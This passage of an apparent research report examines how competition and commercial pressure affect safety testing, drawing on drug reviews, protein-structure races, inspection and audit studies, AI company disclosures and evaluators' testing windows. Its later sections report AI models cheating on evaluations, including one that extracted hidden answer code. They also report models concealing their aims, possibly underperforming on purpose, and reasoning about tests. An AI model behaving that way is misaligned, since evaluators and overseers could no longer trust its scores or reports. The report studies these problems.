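The experiment also never varied competition. Every player had one rival and the same prize, and there was no comparison group in which people developed the technology alone. Since unsafe moves paid more in every round, some people would presumably have chosen them without a rival. The results therefore show how people behave in a race, but not whether the race made them less careful. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game left out the harm to outsiders that makes weak testing a public concern.

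### Deadlines and races to publish

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs against deadlines, which it accepted in return for fees from drug companies. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because such withdrawals are rare.

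FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal that year. Carpenter stood by the finding and, with other co-authors, reported a similar pattern in 2012. Another possible explanation is that difficult applications tend to use up all the available time, so drugs approved just before the deadline may have been more doubtful from the start. In addition, the pressure fell on a regulator that had a deadline to meet but no product to sell.

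The best evidence on racing comes from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on objective measures of quality. Researchers cannot manipulate one of these measures, the resolution of the experimental data. As in Qi's release game, spending more time improves the work but gives a rival the chance to be first.

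Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential, meaning the number of citations predictable from what was known about the protein beforehand. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, an average high-potential structure is worse than roughly three quarters of the low-potential ones.

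Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve. Controlling for complexity changed the results little. They also looked separately at structures from government-funded groups whose task is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20 percent of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other structures. If difficulty explained the poor quality of important structures, these groups should show the same pattern. The link between potential importance and low quality was weaker for them, which suggests that racing is at least part of the cause.

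Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. The researchers said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on the more competitive projects. Unlike Fernández Domingos and Han, Hill and Stein varied competition, but they measured what researchers said they would do rather than their actual behavior.

Fear of being beaten to publication may do more damage than actually being beaten. High-potential structures were only 4 percentage points more likely to be part of an actual race than low-potential ones, an increase of 60 percent from a low base. According to iSchools, an association of information schools, an earlier Hill and Stein survey of 877 structural biologists found that respondents greatly overestimated both how likely they were to be beaten and how much it would hurt them. The actual harm was moderate, as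 runner-up projects were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but usually by repeating the whole experiment, which cost more than it would have for the first team to take longer. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the poor structures has cost a total of between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

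The biologists cut corners on their own work, but testers who check other people's products may be tempted to be lenient because strictness can lose them business. In New York State, licensed garages, petrol stations and car dealers inspect the emission controls of cars. The state fixes the price, so they cannot attract customers by charging less, but they can pass cars that ought to fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the following year. When an owner doesn't return, the station loses repair work as well as the inspection fee.

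Bennett and his co-authors analysed 28 million car inspections at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a station was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher. Only 7 percent of cars fail, so this increase means about one in every 100 cars that should fail passes. The first competitor had roughly three times this effect. New stations, which have few regular customers and often close within two years, responded about four times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones did.

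The researchers never saw anyone cheat, and areas with many competing stations could differ from areas with few in other ways, but two comparisons make their interpretation more convincing. First, stations that inspect only their own organisation's vehicles have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of competitors nearby. Second, competition had less effect where the test was harder to manipulate. Inspectors can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets some of the computer's self-checks. The rules allow two incomplete self-checks in cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one in newer cars, so erasing the codes is harder to get away with in those. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

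Other research suggests that competition discourages misconduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023), a summary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms do worse in the market after misbehaving, but the effect is significant only if they have serious competitors. In theoretical work, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that even markets with many small firms can resist misconduct, for example if firms respond to new competitors by specialising.

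These results can be consistent with the New York study. Competition gives customers more power, so its effect depends on what they want. A driver with a faulty car wants the inspector to miss the fault, while the buyer of a product, like the businesses in Tsoy's model, usually wants the maker to find any faults.

### Changing who pays the auditor

If testers are lenient because they depend on the companies they test, changing how they are hired and paid should make them more honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and send the results to the regulator. No audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors for inaccurate reports.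 Even so, a factory could buy a report for $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the factories in each region for a new system with four changes:

- The experiment assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
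- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

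Of these studies, this one gives the strongest evidence about cause and effect because it used random assignment. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not measure how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditors. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much or more. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the bonuses for accuracy helped in the second year. An AI evaluator that took no money from developers, but whose work nobody checked, would have only part of the package that worked in Gujarat.

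### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices that use AI already leave a public record of both testing before release and faults afterwards. They include programs that look for disease in scans and machines with such software built in. Nearly all of them reach the US market through an FDA procedure called 510(k), which does not require companies to test them on new patients first.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3 percent). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 43 percent of all recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7) for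 devices whose public FDA summary reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or on existing patient data, as for devices whose summary reported some.

The difference between types of company was even larger. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (interval 2.4 to 14.6) after adjustment for validation, medical specialty and period of clearance. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may explain this. They also report that 40 percent of recalled devices from private companies lacked validation, compared with 78 percent from established public companies and 97 percent from smaller public ones. Judging by the arithmetic, these seem to be percentages of recalls rather than devices, so a few devices with many recalls could strongly affect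 them.

Investor pressure is a plausible explanation, but the study did not measure it. Some investors in private companies also want quick results. Sales volume could explain much of the gap. Users have many more chances to notice a fault in a device used by thousands of hospitals than in one used by only five, and the study did not adjust for the number of units in use. Large companies may also have better systems for tracking complaints and issuing recalls. Because a recall requires someone to find a fault and act on it, a company with few recalls is not necessarily careful.

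Hardware is another possible explanation. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices. Companies had recalled 12.1 percent of those that combined software with hardware and 2.1 percent of those that were software alone. After adjustment for other characteristics, the risk of a recall at any given time was 4.45 times as high for the combined devices. If public companies make more of these devices, which seems likely, hardware may explain some of the difference that Lee and colleagues attribute to company type. Their analysis adjusted for specialty but not for hardware.

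The link with testing is also less certain in the later study. Companies had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. After adjustment, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical radiology machine was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, with almost completely overlapping ranges of uncertainty. Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. Poor testing could cause a recall by letting those problems through, so this adjustment may hide some of the effect of testing.

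The counts vary between studies. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found 43 recalled devices among 903, and 13 of those had a reported clinical study. Lee and colleagues collected their data later, which may account for some of the difference. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" Lee's numbers, but did not point to an error.

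### What carries over to AI developers

The response to perceived competition is the finding most likely to apply to AI companies. Like structural biologists, they usually cannot see how far along their rivals are, and Hill and Stein found the same response in more than one field. If AI developers also overestimate the threat, they may drop useful tests to win races that are not happening. But unlike a single scientist, people at a company who want to launch may have to persuade colleagues whose job is to object, and none of these studies examined how such arguments end.

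Developers can also update a model after release, whereas a biologist usually has to repeat the experiment. For ordinary faults, this makes early release less harmful than it was in biology. An update does not help if someone has already used the model to do serious harm, or has downloaded a copy that the developer cannot change.

The New York and Gujarat results apply more to outside evaluators than to a developer's own staff, because evaluators mostly depend on the developer for access and often for future work. Repeat checks should in some ways be easier for AI than for pollution, because a second team can test an exact copy of the same model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the correct result is harder to establish for AI. Gujarat had a legal limit and standard instruments, while two honest teams can get different scores from the same model because one is better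 at elicitation (drawing out what the model can do). Repeat tests would therefore expose invented results more reliably than they would expose half-hearted testing.

Competition affected the New York inspection results where inspectors had room to influence them, which suggests that AI tests are most vulnerable when they give testers similar discretion. Capability evaluations give testers a lot of discretion, because a tester who wants a low score on a dangerous task only has to stop trying early. A fixed set of questions with automatic grading leaves less discretion, although a developer can still choose which set to use.

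The drug study is harder to apply to AI because a regulator's deadline is binding, whereas a developer can postpone its own launch at some commercial cost. A similar study of AI would compare models released just before a fixed date, such as the end of a financial year, with models released at other times. There may be too few frontier models for this, since the drug study produced a very wide range of estimates even with far more products to compare.

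None of the effect sizes should carry over to AI testing. We can't use a 0.7 standard deviation drop in the quality of protein structures to estimate how many days of red teaming a developer would cut because of a rival's launch. All the studies also measure faults that are fairly common or easy to detect, so they provide no information about rare and catastrophic failures, which are the main reason for testing frontier models in biology and cybersecurity.

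The research on medical devices is the closest in subject to the testing of AI systems, but its evidence on commercial pressure is the weakest. It uses stock-exchange listing as a rough proxy for pressure and a published validation study as a rough measure of testing. A better study would need data on what each company spent on testing, which tests it planned and then dropped, and when it had promised investors a launch.

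## What companies disclose about money, staff and computing power

No leading AI developer seems to publish an annual figure for pre-release testing, whether in money, staff or computing power. Companies publish larger totals that include some testing, and journalists and former employees have supplied a few numbers that the companies had not disclosed.

### Totals that mix several kinds of work

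Companies often group testing with other work under the heading of safety. That work includes broader research into methods that could help with any model, such as ways to read a model's internal states. It also includes the work of security staff, who protect the model's files from theft, and content moderators, who remove harmful posts or block abusive users, mostly after a product has launched.

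In written testimony to the US Senate in January 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had around 40,000 people working on safety and security and had invested more than $20 billion in this work since 2016. Much of that effort went into policing Facebook and Instagram, so readers can learn almost nothing from these totals about how much Meta spent on testing its language models.

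Alphabet and Meta do not say in their annual accounts how much they spend on testing AI models. Alphabet, whose accounts include the costs of its subsidiary Google DeepMind, reported $49.3 billion of research and development spending in 2024. Meta reported $43.9 billion. Both totals include work on devices and software unrelated to testing AI models.

Chinese developers have published some unusually exact costs for training, but not for testing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of the model's final training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million processor-hours at an assumed $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and DeepSeek gave no figure for safety tests. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had to disclose its finances when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, seven times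 its revenue, but that total includes the cost of building its models. Alibaba develops its Qwen models inside a much larger retail and cloud business and gives no separate testing cost for them.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, is the most formal source on a frontier developer's finances. American law requires a company to file this document before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading statements in it, so a company has to be more careful than in a blog post.

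The reported spending categories are broad. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in 2025 operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (The Korea Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on an earlier version of the prospectus. The same category reached $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). Neither article gives a separate figure for safety or testing.

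Compute and infrastructure presumably covers the processors that train models, serve customers and run tests. The first-half total doesn't show what share went to testing. If it were one percent, that would be $89 million, enough to run the $320,000 version of the Princeton leaderboard about 280 times.

The prospectus discloses more about the pressures on Anthropic. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue, and the prospectus warns that many of its largest clients have no long-term contract and could stop spending. The Reuters report puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $518 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts them at roughly $800 billion, so the two probably count different things. Either sum gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep revenue growing, because it will owe much of the money whether or not its next model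 is ready.

Anthropic also tells investors that its safety decisions involve commercial goals and competitive pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). This shows that Anthropic recognises the pressure, but it is weak evidence about any particular test and does not establish that the company ever shortened an evaluation because of it. Lawyers include risks generously in a prospectus because leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit.

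About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes several that are relevant to testing. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and the company warns that misbehaving models could undermine that work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their aims, so Anthropic's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Using models as testers should make testing cheaper, but the results then depend on the same kind of system that the tests are meant to check.

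Investors also learn that a harmful incident could bring lawsuits and regulation and drive customers away, and that insurers might not be able to cover a catastrophe.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. He reads the prospectus as a refusal to slow down alone, with the exception of letting outside evaluators work inside the company. That reading needed qualifying five weeks later, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

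Anthropic's legal structure should protect it from some investor pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't easily force an early launch. But the duty to balance interests doesn't require a minimum amount of testing, and a rival's release can put as much pressure on founders as on shareholders.

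OpenAI has also submitted an S-1, but confidentially, so outsiders cannot see the figures until the company publishes the draft. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported the submission on June 8 and noted that the company had not decided when to list. SpaceX, which now owns xAI according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, sold shares to the public in June 2026 and so had to publish a prospectus. The prospectus is comparable in form, but SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so its group totals are a poor guide to what xAI spends on testing.

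### What a week of delay costs

The prospectus allows a rough estimate of what Anthropic loses by releasing a model late. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, or about $626 million a week, though that figure is not the cost of an extra week of testing.

Most of the revenue would arrive anyway, because customers keep paying for the existing models while they wait for the new one. The company loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought in that week, and some of those are just postponed. Serving customers also costs money. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, was about 44 percent in the second quarter.

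Operating profit doesn't measure the cost of a delay either. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the half-year, about $27 million a week, but a delay would not have saved it that money because salaries and research bills continue during a delay. According to Research & Development World, Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter, but that figure covers the whole business, not the effect of one launch.

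A better estimate is

cost of a week's delay = weekly revenue × share lost by waiting × gross margin.

The share lost is a guess, but 5 to 25 percent seems plausible. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the previous quarter. That growth came from more than one release and from wider use of older models, so 25 percent is a high estimate for a single model.

| Share of weekly revenue lost | Cost per week at first-half revenue | Cost per week at third-quarter revenue |
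|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 million | $28 million |
| 10% | $28 million | $57 million |
| 25% | $69 million | $142 million |

At first-half revenue, the cost is between 2 and 11 percent of the $626 million. It could be lower if Anthropic is short of processors, because customers of the new model would then partly displace customers of the old ones. It could be much higher if a delay drives away a large client. If a customer that provides 12 percent of revenue switched to a rival for three months, Anthropic would lose about $430 million at the same margin. A one-week delay is unlikely to cause such a loss, but executives may well have such a customer in mind when they discuss a launch date.

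Even the low estimate of $14 million is seven times the $2 million that EquiStamp's chief executive gave as the top price for the 20 unpublished software flaws in its hard cybersecurity test. It would also pay for more than 40 rounds of the $320,000 leaderboard exercise. For a company of this size, the main burden of a test is the time it adds to the schedule, so a developer that drops a $50,000 trial is probably not doing it to save money.

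The calculation also suggests that a company under pressure would be more likely to cut work that has to happen in sequence than to cut testers or tests that can run at the same time. It could afford to hire more testers and run more tests at once, because tests that finish before the launch date add no delay. But if red teamers find a serious fault late, the developer must repair the model and test it again, and each extra week costs millions. At first-half revenue, a company facing a $1 billion loss from an accident could justify such a week on financial grounds alone only if it made the accident 1.4 to 6.9 percentage points less likely.

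### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for safety on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. It pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to working out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. A new Superalignment team would do the work, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research.

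OpenAI's pledge covered 20 percent of only the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, so the pledged share of its total would shrink as the company bought more. If the supply grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2 percent of the new total. OpenAI also did not explain how it would spread the 20 percent over the four years.

In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. His sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, said OpenAI had repeatedly refused requests for more processors. One told him that there had never been clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. OpenAI could therefore have put off most of the allocation until the final year without strictly breaking its promise, but processors provided in 2027 would not have helped much with the research the team was trying to do in 2024.

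Kahn's report came after both leaders had left. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it.

On July 31, 2024, Altman restated the pledge, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. In a letter to US senators sent the same day, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, maintained that the commitment had always applied to work across the company, not to one team.

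The original announcement partly supports Kwon, because OpenAI wrote in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI pledged the computing power for aligning superintelligence. "Safety efforts" is a much wider category that might include filtering users' requests or testing the next product. The restated pledge could be larger than the first, because it does not limit the 20 percent to computing power secured by 2023. It could also be easier to meet, because more activities count.

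OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing power it has used for either version. The original four-year period ends in July 2027. Even a full account would not show how much computing power went to pre-release testing, because the 2023 pledge was for long-term research. The episode is better evidence of how a company treats safety work when processors are scarce than of how thoroughly it tests a model.

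### Safety teams and their size

Most public headcounts come from journalists or departing employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems and believed in its scientific approach to risk, but it did not give its own count. Kokotajlo's figure is one person's estimate and covers people concerned with long-term risks, not everyone who tests OpenAI's models.

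OpenAI has reorganised this work several times since. In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. In February 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, set up in September 2024, and reassigned its six or seven members. The company described the change as routine reorganisation, which may be true. Testers can do the same work from another department, but a separate team has its own leader and budget, and its members may find it easier to object to a launch than staff who report to the head of the product.

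In August 2024, Rohin Shah and colleagues wrote on the AI Alignment Forum that Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024. They did not give the team's size in that summary, and growth of 37 percent could mean about four new people in a team of ten or 37 in a team of a hundred.

A Washington Post investigation published in February 2026 reported that xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. If so, the team probably could not have run long biology trials and tested several releases a year without a lot of outside help. The number may not include engineers elsewhere in the company who built filters or ran evaluations.

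Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information first reported. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe AI development and that the staff would go on supporting this work. Moving safety specialists closer to the engineers can help them catch faults earlier, but it also places them under managers whose main job is to ship the product.

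Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not seem to publish regular counts of their testers. The counts that exist would be difficult to compare across companies, because one company may hire contractors for red teaming while another uses its own staff or automates the work. A series of counts from one company would be more useful, especially alongside the number of models it released each year, since a team that stays at 30 people while releases double has half as many people for each model.

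### Meta's automated product reviews

New features at Meta must also pass reviews before launch for risks to privacy, children and the wider public. These reviews are broader than tests of an AI model. In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond reported for NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these reviews.

According to their report, which is based on internal documents, a product team using the new process fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an instant decision from an AI system, which identifies risks and lists requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements before launch. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a feature before it could reach users. Now people review a project only in some cases, such as when it raises new risks or the team asks for their opinion.

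Meta told NPR that the automation was meant to simplify decisions, that it covered only low-risk ones, and that the company would still use human expertise for new and complex issues. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Both accounts could be true if most decisions in those areas are minor, though that depends largely on who decides that a change is low-risk.

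A questionnaire records only risks that the people filling it in have noticed or that whoever wrote it thought to ask about. Product teams know their feature well, but they want to launch it and may have little training in privacy or child safety. However, Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work and help a company move quickly, provided people check the system. If automation clears thousands of trivial changes, the remaining reviewers could spend longer on the difficult ones.

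That benefit depends on keeping the reviewers. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta had cut more than 100 jobs in its risk review organisation. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff that the company needed fewer people in some roles because it had moved from individual manual reviews to more consistent automated ones. The change saved Meta time and wages, which is consistent with commercial pressure, but it does not show that harmful features were released. To show whether any were, Meta would have to publish how often the automated system and human reviewers disagreed about the same product, and which of them was right.

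### What company scorecards measure

Several organisations grade developers on safety, but a good grade does not necessarily mean that a company spends generously on it. The most widely cited scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D. Alibaba Cloud received a D−.

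Risk assessment is the area closest to testing. Its indicators include whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to elicit them, whether it runs trials with human participants and whether outsiders test the model before release. The experts judge these mainly from public documents and companies' replies to a survey, so a developer that tests a great deal but publishes little may score worse than one that tests less but describes it well. Anthropic and OpenAI received equal grades, but this does not mean that they spend similar sums on testing, or that either spends enough for the number and ability of its models.

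SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic came first with 35 percent and OpenAI followed with 33. Meta received 22 percent, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. A company can raise its rating by writing a clearer policy, which costs far less than a month of red teaming. Both scorecards can still show what is missing, such as when a developer reports no trials with human participants.

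The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to about 40 in December 2025. The researchers made some indicators more demanding between the two editions, so the drop overstates how much disclosure declined.

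## How much time and access testers get

On April 11, 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in March 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

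The sources blamed competition. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. That would mean commercial pressure shortened testing, but this explanation comes mostly from testers, who did not make the decision. A current tester called the approach reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

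Critics also complained about what OpenAI tested. A former technical employee said it was bad practice to evaluate checkpoints that the company was still developing. OpenAI had promised to check whether specially trained versions of its models could help someone make a biological weapon, but had done so only for older, weaker models. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no standard required the special training. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said automated tests had made the work more efficient and the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

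Comparing six months with a few days is partly misleading, because the six months covered OpenAI's whole effort to test and repair GPT-4, while the few days were the time that particular testers had with a nearly finished model. Outside testers also had limited access to GPT-4. The team that later became METR tested earlier versions of it, could not train the model further to draw out its abilities, and never had the version that OpenAI released.

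### Published testing windows

A testing window is the time between testers' first access to a model and its release. Developers do not disclose it consistently. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and none covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI. Three cover Chinese models that METR tested without their developers' involvement.

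The best records concern OpenAI and Anthropic. They include OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and its card for o3 and o4-mini, as well as METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) adds a case involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Where the full access window is unknown, the table gives the time the evaluator spent on the model.

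| Model and release | Evaluator and time | Version and access | Limit on the result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | METR's predecessor, time not published | Earlier versions, no further training | Did not cover the released model | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR, 15 days | Earlier checkpoints, some of OpenAI's own results | Outputs might not reveal deliberate underperformance | OpenAI |
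| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR, three weeks | Written reasoning in some tests, background information | A capable model could have undermined the tests | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Apollo Research, time not published | Capped access to the model's reasoning | The model often reasoned about the purpose of the test | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR, November 4 to 14 | Two checkpoints, some written reasoning | Late notice of a bug, unverified assurances | METR |
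| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, time not published | Not the final safeguards | Could not confirm that the final safeguards worked | Transformer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR, time not published | Final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning | Cheating left no reliable score | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR, 10 business days | Mainly scores and answers from Anthropic | Only three tasks of METR's own | Anthropic |
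| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR, 10 business days | Five tasks | Did not check compliance with Anthropic's thresholds | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR, time not published | Early snapshot | Did not cover later changes | METR |

METR's known testing periods range from about ten days to three weeks, with no clear decline since April 2025. This is some evidence against the idea that testing time keeps shrinking, but the sample is small and METR is one of the best-connected evaluators. Groups given only a few days may not publish anything. Testing time at the government institutes is harder to judge. OpenAI gave both the British institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, early access to o3 and o4-mini, but did not specify the number of days in its system card. A claim attributed to the research organisation RAND, that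 evaluation times have fallen by 40 to 60 percent, cannot be used as evidence without the original study.

Two weeks of testing also covers less than it used to, because models can do longer tasks, which take more time to write and check. METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour and a half for o3 and, on METR's usual scoring, 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR does not consider the second figure robust, but the increase is not in doubt.

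### A log of one evaluation

METR published a timeline of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released on November 19, 2025. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4. The next day, it received a version with visible reasoning and sent OpenAI questions about how the model had been trained. It received a new checkpoint on November 7. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on November 10 and confirmed on November 11 that the newer checkpoint was final.

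On November 12, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results from an early checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. All results in the published report date from after the bug notice, except those explicitly attributed to the early checkpoint. METR therefore had about two days of its ten-day window to collect the main results before sending the preliminary report, although it may have added some before publication.

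Early checkpoints are useful for finding problems in the tests. METR read through many of the early checkpoint's failed attempts and found seven tasks that were faulty or unclear. Excluding those tasks raised the final model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, which did not change METR's judgement of the risk. Early checkpoints do harm mainly when testers test them instead of the final model.

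METR also tried giving the model its tools through OpenAI's own Codex software, but infrastructure problems kept it from comparing the two setups on exactly the same tasks. It examined the model's written reasoning in only 81 attempts and hopes to do so for all its main tests in future.

### Which parts automation can shorten

The November log partly supports OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times. METR repeated most of an evaluation within days because software ran the tasks and graded many of them. An automated monitor then searched 385 attempts for cheating and flagged 27, so people had to read only 7 percent of the attempts. The monitor had caught 95 percent of the known cheating in earlier examples.

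Human review still mattered because it showed that 13 of the 27 flagged attempts were not cheating. METR marked the other 14 as failures, which lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes but did not change the conclusion.

How METR scored cheating mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. More computing power would have produced more attempts, but someone would still have had to decide how to score the ones that involved cheating.

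Other work can go faster if a company hires more people. OpenAI reports that more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, an average of about 12.5 hours each. In principle, they could have worked in parallel and finished in two working days. The total measures testing effort but not how long OpenAI had to act on the results. The Microsoft AI Red Team used more than 70 experts and software that generated almost a million hostile conversations, and still spent several weeks on the model.

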